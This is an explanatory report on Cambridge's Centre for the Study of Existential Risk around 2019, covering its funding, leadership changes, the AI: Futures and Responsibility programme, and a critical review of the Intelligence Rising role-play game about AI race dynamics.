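# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2019: a new executive director, an AI role-play game and a research bibliography

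## What the centre was and how it worked in 2019

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge University research centre. Its staff study events that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to make them less likely. In 2019 it was small, spending roughly £800,000 a year. Catherine Rhodes took over as executive director in April, Shahar Avin was running a role-play game about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), and other researchers were using volunteers and machine learning to keep a bibliography of the field up to date. The centre also had a much wider programme of work on pandemics, climate, investment, law and moral philosophy.

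An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the collapse of human civilisation, as CSER (2020) used the term in a report on its work over the preceding winter. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines it more narrowly as a threat to the existence of the whole species, which would exclude a collapse with survivors. The relative importance of preventing extinction and preventing collapse was an open question at the centre. In its September report, CSER (2019) listed a summer visitor, Siebe Rozendal, who worked on this question with the philosopher Simon Beard.

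A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm on a very large scale, but definitions of how large vary widely. The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), CSER's bibliography, uses a threshold of about 10 million deaths. A HuffPost article about a report from the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project gives a threshold of a tenth of the world's population, which in 2019 meant more than 700 million people. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would meet only the first threshold.

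Three people founded CSER in 2012: Huw Price, Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the cosmologist and Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur and co-founder of Skype. Price, who served as the centre's academic director, became interested in existential risk after a chance encounter with Tallinn, according to *Huw Price*, a short biography from the Berggruen Institute. In an early funding update, CSER reported that new sponsors would cover a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing and media work. It also reported that the European Research Council had ranked its bid for a large research grant highly but rejected it in the final round. The centre was small for its first few years and made its first hire in 2015.

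CSER is part of the university, and for at least one major grant it came under the Faculty of Philosophy, presumably because Price held his chair there. Its closest neighbour was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge-based centre founded in 2015 that works only on AI. The two shared staff. Jess Whittlestone, for example, was a postdoctoral researcher at CFI when she joined CSER for a project on foresight and AI policy. The centres also came to run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility.

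### Research areas and aims

CSER divided its research into four areas: global catastrophic biological risks, extreme risks and the global environment, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risks.

CSER's work on biological risks in 2019 leaned towards policy. Rhodes contributed to three submissions to a UK parliamentary inquiry into biosecurity, including one under her own name on how well international bodies coordinate. CSER also worked with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC), a Cambridge group that launched at the House of Lords in July. In October Luke Kemp led a "horizon scan" of biological engineering, an exercise in which experts try to identify emerging issues early. A 2016 scan had produced a list of 20 issues.

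The environmental work was more varied. Partha Dasgupta, the economist who chaired CSER's management board, published a co-edited book on the mass extinction of species and his own book on population ethics. Asaf Tzachor wrote about ways to grow animal feed with less damage to the environment. Ellen Quigley studied what large investors could do about climate change. She argued that an investor who owns shares in nearly every company also owns the ones that pollution harms, so it has a selfish reason to make the polluters stop. But if such an investor could make whole industries act together for its own profit, it would most obviously ask for higher prices, as a cartel does, and it is not clear why protecting the climate or biodiversity would come first.

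The fourth area, managing extreme technological risks, covered questions common to all the others. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* starts from the hypothesis that people from different disciplines, working on these dangers in one centre, will find things that specialists would miss. One paper in this area, for example, compared the methods researchers use to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. It assessed their rigour, how they handle uncertainty, how useful they are to researchers with few resources, and their use in policy. It found that no single method was best, and that people in the field often continue to cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

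CSER's three stated aims across the four areas were understanding, impact and field-building. Understanding meant research, such as *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Kemp and Rhodes, 2019), a survey of the international rules and institutions for eight kinds of global catastrophic hazard and two "drivers" that make such hazards worse. Kemp and Rhodes found clusters of dedicated regulation around nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons, though they often doubted that the regulation worked. The hazards without such a cluster included asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight).

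CSER used "impact" to mean getting governments and companies to act. Its main effort outside AI was *Managing global catastrophic risks*, a report for national policy-makers and the first of a planned series. It dealt only with how governments can come to understand such risks; later parts were to cover preventing, preparing for and responding to them, and talking to the public about them. The University of Cambridge announced the report on 13 August in a press release, *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks* (2019). The listed risks were environmental tipping points, harmful uses of AI, misuse or accidents in biotechnology, pandemics, and nuclear weapons. CSER's staff then discussed the report with policy-makers in London, New York, Washington, San Francisco and Canberra.

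Field-building meant bringing more people into the subject. CSER ran its first internship scheme that summer, with four visitors. One of them, Nathaniel Cooke, worked with Kemp on why civilisations collapse and contributed substantially to a database Kemp was compiling on their rise and fall. CSER also counted public events as field-building, including *Ground Zero Earth*, an exhibition in February and March by five artists on the theme of existential risk.

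### Money

CSER depended on fixed-term grants. Its first large one, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, provided $2,744,668 between October 2015 and September 2018 for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project directed by Price that gave the fourth research area its name. The foundation's next grant provided $1,606,435 from December 2019 to November 2022 for *A Science of Global Risk*, led by Rees. The plan for this project was to develop tools for forecasting global risks and modelling how they connect, make practical policy proposals, and increase the number of people who would use the research. Spread evenly, the first grant came to about $915,000 a year and the second to about $535,000, so CSER needed other funders more than it had before.

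One of CSER's funders was the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that passes money from Trinity College to the rest of the university. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists an award of £668,145 over five years towards salaries at CSER. Its *Annual Report* for 2017–18 describes the same award as partial support for three research associates. The award averages about £134,000 a year, or a sixth of what CSER spent in 2018–19.

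The trustees made that decision a full year before Rhodes took over. CSER's announcement, *Fundraising Success*, is undated, but CSER counted it among its activity of late 2019 and the first weeks of 2020. The delay in announcing it may have to do with matching funds, which the Isaac Newton Trust usually required recipients to find. Its staff noted that some awards lapse because recipients find none. By the time of the announcement, CSER had matching funds from "generous philanthropists and foundations" and could plan for 2019 to 2024. Rhodes and her predecessor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that CSER had gone from a "start-up" to an established part of the university.

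They thanked nine other donors by name, without saying how much any of them gave. Besides the Templeton grants, one amount is recorded elsewhere, $40,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in its first round of grants in 2019. That fund's starting capital came from another charity that Tallinn had financed, so some of this money came indirectly from a founder of the centre.

Most of the money went on people. These are the posts that CSER tied to a particular source of funds in its reports of September 2019 and February 2020:

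| Post | Source of funds | Length or start |
|---|---|---|
| Research associate, global justice and the governance of global risks | Isaac Newton Trust | To 2023 |
| Research associate, population, sustainability and environmental risk | Grantham Foundation | 36 months |
| Research associate, responsible innovation and extreme technological risk | Mainly Templeton World Charity Foundation | 12 months |
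| Two part-time research assistants for Quigley | Her project with the university's chief financial officer | To June 2020 |
| Research associates in communication and in public policy, and a part-time assistant for Rees | Templeton World Charity Foundation (*A Science of Global Risk*) | From January to March 2020 |
| Up to three research associates and one senior research associate | A grant that CSER did not name | To August 2024 |

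CSER spent £789,000 in 2017–18 and £801,000 in 2018–19. It planned to spend about £1.1 million in 2019–20 before dropping back to £880,000. It expected its funding to start running down in early 2021, and all its existing grants were due to end by mid-2024. The centre could fairly be called "established" because it had five years of support in sight, but it had no endowment.

### How far to trust the record

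Most of the available information about CSER's year comes from the public versions of reports it wrote for its management board about every six months. These are good evidence for plain facts such as who joined, which papers came out and which workshops took place. Where outside records exist, for example on the two main grants and the policy report, they support CSER's account.

The reports contain errors. The April 2019 report (CSER, 2019) dated a meeting in Parliament on the UK's readiness for pandemics to November 2019, seven months after the report came out. The meeting had already happened, so the year must be 2018.

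Claims of influence need much more caution. In the same April report, CSER credited Quigley's study of business school rankings with contributing to a rethink by the two leading publishers of such rankings. Its only evidence was the order of events. Quigley presented the study in Davos and Shanghai, and four days later the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its method. The study may have prompted the review, but four days is very little time for a newspaper to read a report and decide to overhaul its rankings. Either the discussions had started earlier or the review was coming anyway.

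Two CSER researchers sent in comments on the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. In April CSER wrote that its advice had helped to influence the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The guidelines had come out on 8 April, so they could hardly have affected much behaviour yet. By September CSER was saying instead that they reflected its advice and were "likely to affect" policy and companies. This is easier to believe, but it doesn't show what the guidelines would have looked like without CSER.

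CSER reported 14,000 website visitors over 90 days in April, 11,243 over two months in September and 12,202 over two months the following February. That is a rise from about 4,700 a month to about 6,100. The figures don't show whether any of the visitors did anything as a result.

In December 2019 an independent reviewer, writing for people who wanted to donate to AI safety work, tried to judge what each organisation in the field had produced against what it had spent. The reviewer gave CSER's budget and commented on eleven of its publications, only three of them mainly about AI, but did not work out anything like a cost per result. The comments were mixed. The reviewer liked a paper by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard on whether it would be wrong for humanity to choose its own extinction by unanimous agreement. On some moral views it would not be, since nobody would be left to complain.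 Kaczmarek and Beard replied that it would wrong earlier generations, whose sacrifices for posterity would lose much of their point. The reviewer thought this clever but doubted that it would persuade many people. The reviewer found the policy report introductory, and worried that working on so many different topics might make the centre less effective.

The reviewer wrote the final verdicts in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The decoded verdict on CSER was that its research was not focused enough to justify a donation for work on AI risk. CSER had seen a draft of its entry, and its only response visible in the published version concerns its finances.

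The reviewer based that verdict on CSER's papers, admitted to not knowing how to value its workshops and its work with Parliament, and covered risks other than AI only briefly. A donor interested only in AI had reason to take the complaint about focus seriously, because most of the CSER papers under review were about something else. Someone who cared about pandemics or the collapse of civilisations might instead have given because of that range of topics.

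## The change of executive director and the growth of a separate AI programme

In April 2019 Catherine Rhodes became CSER's executive director, with "primary responsibility" for leading and managing its research and operations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director, became co-director. Simon Beard, who now goes by SJ Beard, started as academic programme manager. Haydn Belfield stayed on as academic project manager and Clare Arnstein as research project administrator. CSER announced these staffing arrangements in three sentences of its September report and gave no reason for the handover. The staff section of its April report covered new researchers and visitors but did not mention the handover.

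CSER described Rhodes's duties but not those of a co-director. In an undated advertisement for Beard's post, *Academic Programme Manager, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, CSER wanted someone to manage the postdoctoral researchers, plan research programmes and their budgets, seek new funding and publish papers. Beard therefore probably handled much of the daily running of research.

### The two directors

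Ó hÉigeartaigh took a doctorate in genome evolution and then moved into research management. From 2011 to 2014 he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology, according to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). At Oxford he also set up a partnership with the reinsurance industry to model catastrophic risks. From 2013 he worked with CSER's founders to get the centre running, and in 2015 and 2016 he helped to build CFI.

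The profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists him as leading CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020. That period extends past the date when Rhodes took charge of research. Either the dates are approximate or he kept some projects after the handover, which would be normal for a co-director.

Rhodes's background was in international relations. Her doctorate was part of a project at Bradford to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. At Manchester from 2008 to 2015, she studied how international organisations take scientific advice and who governs the use of genetic resources. According to CSER's biography of her, she is interested in the dangers posed by technologies, by bad or missing governance, and by the two in combination. She had been an academic project manager at the centre for three years, and also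 held a research post at the biosecurity group BioRISC.

Her work as director in 2019 stayed close to those subjects. The three submissions on biosecurity went to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. She co-wrote one, which grew out of a discussion at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and led the drafting of another for BioRISC. In July she chaired the foresight group at a NATO-sponsored workshop in Lausanne on threats from synthetic biology. She also joined a policy roundtable on technologies that need global coordination, co-organised by the Cabinet Office's G7 and G20 team.

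On 21 January 2020, Rhodes and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, spoke at a closed briefing for MPs on why government departments find it hard to coordinate against biological threats, CSER reported the following month. The UK confirmed its first Covid-19 cases on 31 January. During the pandemic, Rhodes told a UK parliamentary committee that the national biological security strategy clearly needed updating, according to the transcript. She said many of its assumptions were implicit and could do with rethinking now that the country's lack of preparedness was plain.

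### The AI work around Ó hÉigeartaigh

Nearly all of Ó hÉigeartaigh's recorded activity in 2019 was about AI, before and after April. In January he and colleagues ran SafeAI, a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In August he helped to organise a similar workshop, AISafety, at another large AI conference. The workshops were meant to introduce ordinary machine learning researchers to safety research and give them somewhere to publish it. SafeAI attracted more than 20 papers. CSER took credit for encouraging their authors, though some would presumably have written the papers anyway.

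For the July workshop, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huw Price and the philosopher Yang Liu invited researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong to Cambridge to discuss obstacles to international cooperation on AI. They also wanted to connect several existing efforts to build trust between China and the West. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2020 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on the same problem, argues that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding damages trust between the regions, relative to real disagreement about values. It adds that countries can agree on practical rules while disagreeing about the principles behind them, and it recommends translating key documents, exchanging researchers and setting joint research agendas.

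These measures are cheap and probably worth taking, but translation does little to reduce rivalry, because two governments can understand each other well and still be rivals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote to the United Nations High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with Luke Kemp, Belfield and Zoe Cremer, about the problems AI raises and some options for governing it internationally. The panel, which Melinda Gates and Jack Ma co-chaired, chose their advice as one of five submissions to feature at an online meeting, from more than 150 it received. This is better evidence than most of CSER's claims of influence because somebody outside the centre made the choice, but it shows only that the panel found the advice interesting. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to write project proposals for the safety group of the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and researchers together.

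Jess Whittlestone, whose post connected CSER with CFI, brought in work on the ethics of AI already in use. She was the lead author of a long report that surveyed about a dozen sets of AI principles and suggested studying next where principles conflict in practice. For instance, a hospital might diagnose patients more accurately by pooling records that the patients would rather keep private, and a list that endorses both accuracy and privacy does not help the hospital choose between them.

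The most technical project was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks rather than one or a few. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, funded it with $220,000 from its 2018 AGI Safety Grant Program. The grant is listed in the institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Valencia and CFI, led the work with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

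CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a project to look for kinds of general automation that are both safe and efficient, and to map the risks under different approaches to building AGI. The project started from the distinction between generality and performance. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be useless at everything else.

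Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had already pointed out, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, that safety papers usually study one problem, such as whether people can safely interrupt a system, in one type of AI. This makes it hard to know whether the findings apply to other types. In 2020 the same four researchers and Whittlestone tested how common this was. They separated "artefacts", the kinds of system people build, from "techniques", the methods for building them, and counted how safety research was spread across both. They found it heavily concentrated on a few and judged that it did not look far enough ahead. A second paper, which CSER (2020) listed in its report for that summer, proposed measuring a system's generality, its capability and people's control over it as three separate quantities, but calculated them only for simple agents in a toy setting.

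The grant also paid for a new researcher, John Burden, who was due to start in July 2020.

### The case for joining near-term and long-term research

Whittlestone's report and the AGI project would normally belong to two different fields. In January 2019, before the handover, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave of CFI argued against keeping these fields apart. Their two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), appeared in the first issue of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They wrote that one group of researchers works on immediate or imminent problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, while another works on less certain and more distant ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They called it a mistake to treat the two sets of problems as unconnected, as people often do.

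They gave each side a reason to pay attention to the other. Those who worry about the distant future should care about present-day work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect how things turn out later. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have staff and legal powers in place when something more dangerous comes along. Those who work on current problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

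The first reason is stronger than the second, because institutions tend to last and rules written for one technology are often stretched to cover the next. The second reason relies on long-range forecasts of AI, which have a poor record and which a researcher studying biased loan decisions may not need. Even where connections exist, a researcher with one grant and three years still has to decide how much time to spend on them.

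In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl went further and objected to giving the distinction so much prominence, since people use it ambiguously and inconsistently. "Near-term" can mean that a problem is already here, that researchers understand it fairly well, or that it comes from today's machine learning. These often go together, but they don't have to. Most people count autonomous weapons as a near-term issue, yet their worst effects could be very large and are poorly understood. On this view, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right to want the two groups to talk, but by describing them as two groups they prolonged the division they criticised.

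The comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* also works as a rationale for a joint programme, since it gives CSER a reason to care about present-day AI policy and CFI a reason to care about catastrophe.

### AI: Futures and Responsibility

That programme is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. There is no sign that it existed in April 2019, when he stepped down, or that he stepped down to start it. CSER's reports of September 2019 and February 2020 describe much AI work but never mention AI:FAR. In September 2020 CSER introduced Burden and Whittlestone as new members of its own staff, without mentioning a joint programme.

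The earliest trace of AI:FAR is on its website, where three screenshots on the *Research themes* page have file names dated 20 November 2020. The page therefore went up on that day or later, though the team may have been using the name for some time. Neither centre seems to have published a launch date, so late 2020 is the best estimate.

Some of the work on that page is older than the name AI:FAR, including a report on how AI developers can back up their promises with evidence that outsiders can check. Belfield, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it with colleagues at other institutions. Avin had co-led a workshop on ways of building trust in AI development in April 2019. AI:FAR seems to be mainly a name for work that people at the two centres were already doing together.

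AI:FAR's stated purpose is to shape the long-term effects of AI so that they are safe and good for humanity, and it has three aims.

The first is to understand how AI might have extreme or lasting effects on society. Cremer and Whittlestone, for example, tried to identify technical milestones that would warn of a coming breakthrough. Their paper won the best paper prize at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-organised. The team also uses exercises, such as Avin's role-play game, in which people explore possible futures together.

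The second aim is to find interventions that would do good across a wide range of futures, since nobody knows which one is coming. This rules out a plan that works very well if AGI arrives in five years but does harm if it takes fifty. Better ways to check what companies say about their systems would qualify, because they are useful in both cases. However, a plan may still fail in a future that nobody has tested it against.

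The third is to get recommendations adopted, by working with governments, companies and others. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh sat on the steering committee of a group on AI and pandemics at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body set up by governments.

The 2020 projects included AI in farming and in the response to Covid-19, but the team now describes itself as heavily focused on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that build them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility* divides the work into four projects: foresight, governance and ethics, safety and security, and the global politics of AI.

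### Who has led the centre since

Ó hÉigeartaigh's move into AI was gradual, and he went back to running CSER partway through it.

| Period | Head of CSER | Title |
|---|---|---|
| To April 2019 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director |
| April 2019 to 2021 | Catherine Rhodes | Executive Director |
| 2021 to mid-2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Acting or Interim Director |
| July 2023 to about the end of 2024 | Matthew Connelly | Director |
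| From March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director |

Rhodes's biographies don't include her reason for leaving. She remains an affiliate of both CSER and BioRISC, according to CSaP's *Dr Catherine Rhodes*. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work in 2021 extended beyond AI. According to CSER (2022), between May and September he met a Cabinet minister, Penny Mordaunt, and the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat to discuss the country's resilience to extreme risks.

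In May 2023 CSER named Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who has written about state secrecy and population control, as its next director (CSER, 2023). It said that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay and spend more time on AI governance and safety. A $1 million grant supported Connelly's appointment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute's support let CSER fund the director's post for a full five years.

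Connelly left after about eighteen months to oversee Columbia's AI initiatives. CSER's advertisement for a successor, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered only one year from January 2025, although the centre had called itself established five years earlier. CSER wanted that year to make the case for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of its new master's degree.

Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who works on nuclear war, arrived in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She had been a research affiliate of the centre, and in 2019 she had written a chapter with Avin on machine learning and nuclear weapons. She has stayed longer than the one year advertised, as the University of Cambridge was still calling her the "new Director" in May 2026.

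Ó hÉigeartaigh's main post is now at CFI. *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a page from the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge institute that houses both centres, lists him as associate director and programme director at CFI. CSER's staff list of January 2025 already listed him as an alumnus. Burden has also moved from CSER to CFI, as co-director of AI:FAR. Avin was still on CSER's staff at the start of 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh has kept up the contacts with China and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

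## The role-play game about the future of AI

In Shahar Avin's role-play game, a few people act as governments and technology companies and play through a decade or so of AI development in about four hours. A facilitator decides what the players' actions lead to and describes the changed world at the start of each turn. Avin wanted to explore how the future might go and to give people who work on AI or AI policy some practice at decisions they might one day face.

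The game began in July 2017, when Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and tried a three-person exercise with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an undated page about the game. Avin kept running free-form games. CSER counted over a dozen in its *Six Month Report* of April 2019 and had counted over thirty by September, so he probably ran more in those five months than in all the time before. Groups ranged from 3 people to 70, and some players came from leading AI labs.

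That spring Avin also received $40,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The fund announced the grant in *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), though the payout date was 21 March. Avin had asked for money to scale up the role-play and help new researchers enter the field, and the fund's managers expected him to hire a research assistant. They liked his past work, and several people they trusted had recommended him, but they gave no assessment of the game itself.

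The grant came before the game had its name. In September 2019, Avin and others spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute turning the free-form exercise into a tabletop game with rules. CSER recorded the following February that Avin was calling it Intelligence Rising by 7 October, when he updated his colleagues on it.

CSER's reports conflict on who helped him that summer. In September CSER wrote that Ross Gruetzemacher, a visitor from Auburn University in Alabama, had worked on accountability gaps in military uses of AI, and that another visitor, Amritha Jayanti, had worked on forecasting AI progress and mapping scenarios. In February it credited Jayanti with the accountability work and said Gruetzemacher had contributed "substantially" to the game. The September report probably has the two entries swapped, since Gruetzemacher wrote his doctoral dissertation on forecasting AI and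 co-wrote the first paper on the game.

The team's account of the game's history is also slightly inconsistent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox of Oxford had improved the free-form exercise together for two years from 2017, but the paper also gives 2019 as the year of Gruetzemacher's first game and 2020 as the year of Fox's.

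### The case for role-play

Avin compared ways of thinking about AI's future in a 2019 survey, which reappeared in a CSER anthology as *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024). He did not think any method could reliably predict the future of AI. But he thought a good method could widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer things surprise them, and give them a common language for discussing which futures to aim for.

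He found problems with all the usual methods. Novelists and film-makers have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm. Popular fiction also represents a narrow range of people, and nobody holds its creators to account for misleading their audience. Experts writing within one discipline argue more carefully but predict badly, since each understands only part of the problem and has few chances to learn from earlier forecasts. A survey can pool many experts' opinions but leaves out their reasons, and the experts may all be wrong in the same way. Getting experts from different fields to work together helps, although a small group can miss things and a large one can become unmanageable.

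Avin concluded that the most promising methods might be those in which people help build the future they are studying, such as workshops, scenarios and role-plays. These methods would need to be realistic, draw on many fields and use data. According to an introductory note in the anthology, this conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising. But Avin had been running games for about two years when the survey came out, so the games may equally have led him to the conclusion.

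Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, took a list of suitable conditions from earlier writers on games and forecasting. Role-play suits a high-stakes problem when:

- the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact;
- nobody has a clear list of the choices open to them;
- many complex organisations may have to work together;
- people expect large changes, since for small ones they could extrapolate from the past;
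- the decision-makers are in conflict, which pushes players to invent moves that a lone planner would miss.

AI easily meets all five conditions, as would a world war or the break-up of a large country. The conditions mostly describe problems that other methods handle badly, which is a reason to try role-play but doesn't show that it does any better.

There is some evidence that role-play can help predict people's decisions. Avin and colleagues cited work by the forecasting researchers Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions that parties to a conflict would make. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. However, the researchers could check those predictions against actual outcomes, which nobody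 can yet do for a game about 2035, and the game's players also have to imagine the technology they are arguing over.

Avin and colleagues also cited experiments in which people with the same information made different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. They took this as a reason to use larger and more varied groups. It is also a reason for caution, because whoever chooses the roles can influence the forecasts.

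### The free-form game

At first the game had almost no rules. Players usually chose their own roles, and over some thirty games they represented governments, armies, companies, campaign groups and bodies such as the EU. They could try anything they had time for. They launched research projects, broke up technology companies, poached researchers, spied on rivals and interfered with public debate. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role and find out which strategic questions interested them.

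A game had 4 to 8 turns, each representing one or two years, and its scenario started between 2020 and 2028. In each turn the players negotiated and then took private and public actions. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator, and told the players in private or in the next update on the state of the world. After the game, the facilitator revealed anything still secret, and the players discussed what had surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with.

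Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. This is sensible, because a game in which everybody always did the most likely thing would contain fewer surprises than real history.

Avin and colleagues published the final state of one Cambridge game, in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. In the game's 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, but most people are content because of universal basic income and other social services. Several sources have confirmed to the *New York Times* that somebody has developed AGI, and their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. China is preparing to establish a small city on Mars, whose first 10,000 citizens will arrive that year.

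The facilitator determined both the technological progress and the effects of the players' actions, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the players. With another facilitator, the same three people making the same choices might not have developed AGI or reached Mars. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. They tried to keep that view sound by following AI research closely and inviting criticism after each game.

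### The game with rules

The semi-structured version replaced some of these decisions by the facilitator with fixed rules. It had eight players in four pairs: the Chinese president and minister of national defence, the US president and secretary of defense, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company). Players still negotiated and took public and private actions, but AI research followed a technology tree, a chart showing which advances players had to make before they could attempt later ones. Cards described the products each technology made possible and their effects on the scores.

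Each organisation had a limited supply of "talent", meaning AI researchers, to divide between research and products, openly or in secret. The team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Avin and colleagues did not give the number needed for success. If a project needed at least one six, one unit of talent would give it a 1 in 6 chance, or about 17%. With three units, the chance of rolling no sixes would be 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 58%, so the project would succeed about 42% of the time. With six units, it would succeed about 67% of the time.

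Under that assumption, each extra unit adds less than the one before. A team that wanted as many advances as possible would spread its talent over several projects, while a team racing for one particular technology would put all its talent into it and waste some effort. Players could also change how talent was distributed, for example by poaching it. The designers made talent scarce to create competition.

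A score called "world chaos" stood for global instability. It covered harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems such as inequality or climate change.

### What the early games suggested

Avin and colleagues reported a few preliminary patterns from the semi-structured games, two of which matter most for AI policy. First, players often had to cooperate on safety and accept some limits on destabilising uses of AI for all of them to reach a good outcome. Cooperation came more easily when they started early or could see a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion. Second, in almost every game the players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous.

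Both patterns are plausible, but these games are weak evidence for them. The team had played only a small number of semi-structured games and did not say how many. Most of the thirty-odd events were free-form games, which varied so much that the team found it difficult to identify patterns in them. The team also had no control group, such as similar players who discussed the same scenario without the game or played under different rules. The people who designed and ran the games also judged what had happened in them.

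The rules may also have produced the results. Teams could use talent only for research and products, so a team that wanted to slow down would have had to leave some of it idle, which few people do in any game. If the designers believed that uncontrolled competition over AI was dangerous, they would also naturally write a game in which it went badly.

Some other observations are more convincing because the designers had less reason to expect or want them. Many players did not know what the head of an AI lab does. As the number of possible projects grew, players felt overwhelmed and picked at random, settled for something good enough, or fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues thought this might happen to real decision-makers too, but admitted that the rules partly caused it. Some players went around the rules and invented new products or organisations.

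The evidence for the game's value as training was that most players said they would like to play again, which shows that they enjoyed it but not that they learned anything true.

Avin and colleagues named two further limits. The game shows the world from the position of powerful people and leaves out people who are affected by AI but have little say in it. It also assumes fast technological progress, because they did not think they could run a realistic game set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They pointed out this bias to players after every game.

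### Forty-three games

The team held a second design workshop in February 2020, then built an online version of the game for the pandemic and returned to playing in person in 2022. Each team of players could now take two free-form policy actions a turn. The game tracked each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and the rules set out how teams could win and how everyone could lose. The top of the technology tree was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

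Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games of this version from between September 2020 and July 2024. They released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Their data were the memories of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the notes from their own games. The three separately wrote answers to questions about the games' main lessons, recurring patterns, and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped the answers.

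They reported that companies usually raced one another and left safety until late, that spying and hacking were widespread, and that losing sides often attacked the leader near the end of the game. The best endings nearly always involved coordination between states or companies, and military conflict never improved an ending. The facilitators came away more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

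The study largely resolves the objection about sample size, since 43 games and almost 200 hours of play are a reasonable basis for finding patterns, and the team excluded games that used a major rule change from 2023. It does much less to address the other objections. There was still no control group. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had shared lessons for years, so their three accounts were not independent. They completed the standard record form for only 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations.

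The problem of rules that produce the results is worse than in the early games, because the later paper describes the rules in more detail:

| What the facilitators saw | What in the game could have produced it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpaced governments, which reacted late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Full nationalisation of AI companies was harder in the US than in China | US attempts had to pass extra checks, standing for opposition in Congress or the courts |
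| Agreements to slow down or share AI usually broke | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to cheat |
| A switch from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupted agreements | Players decided how the new president would behave, and the facilitators thought them bad at switching parties |

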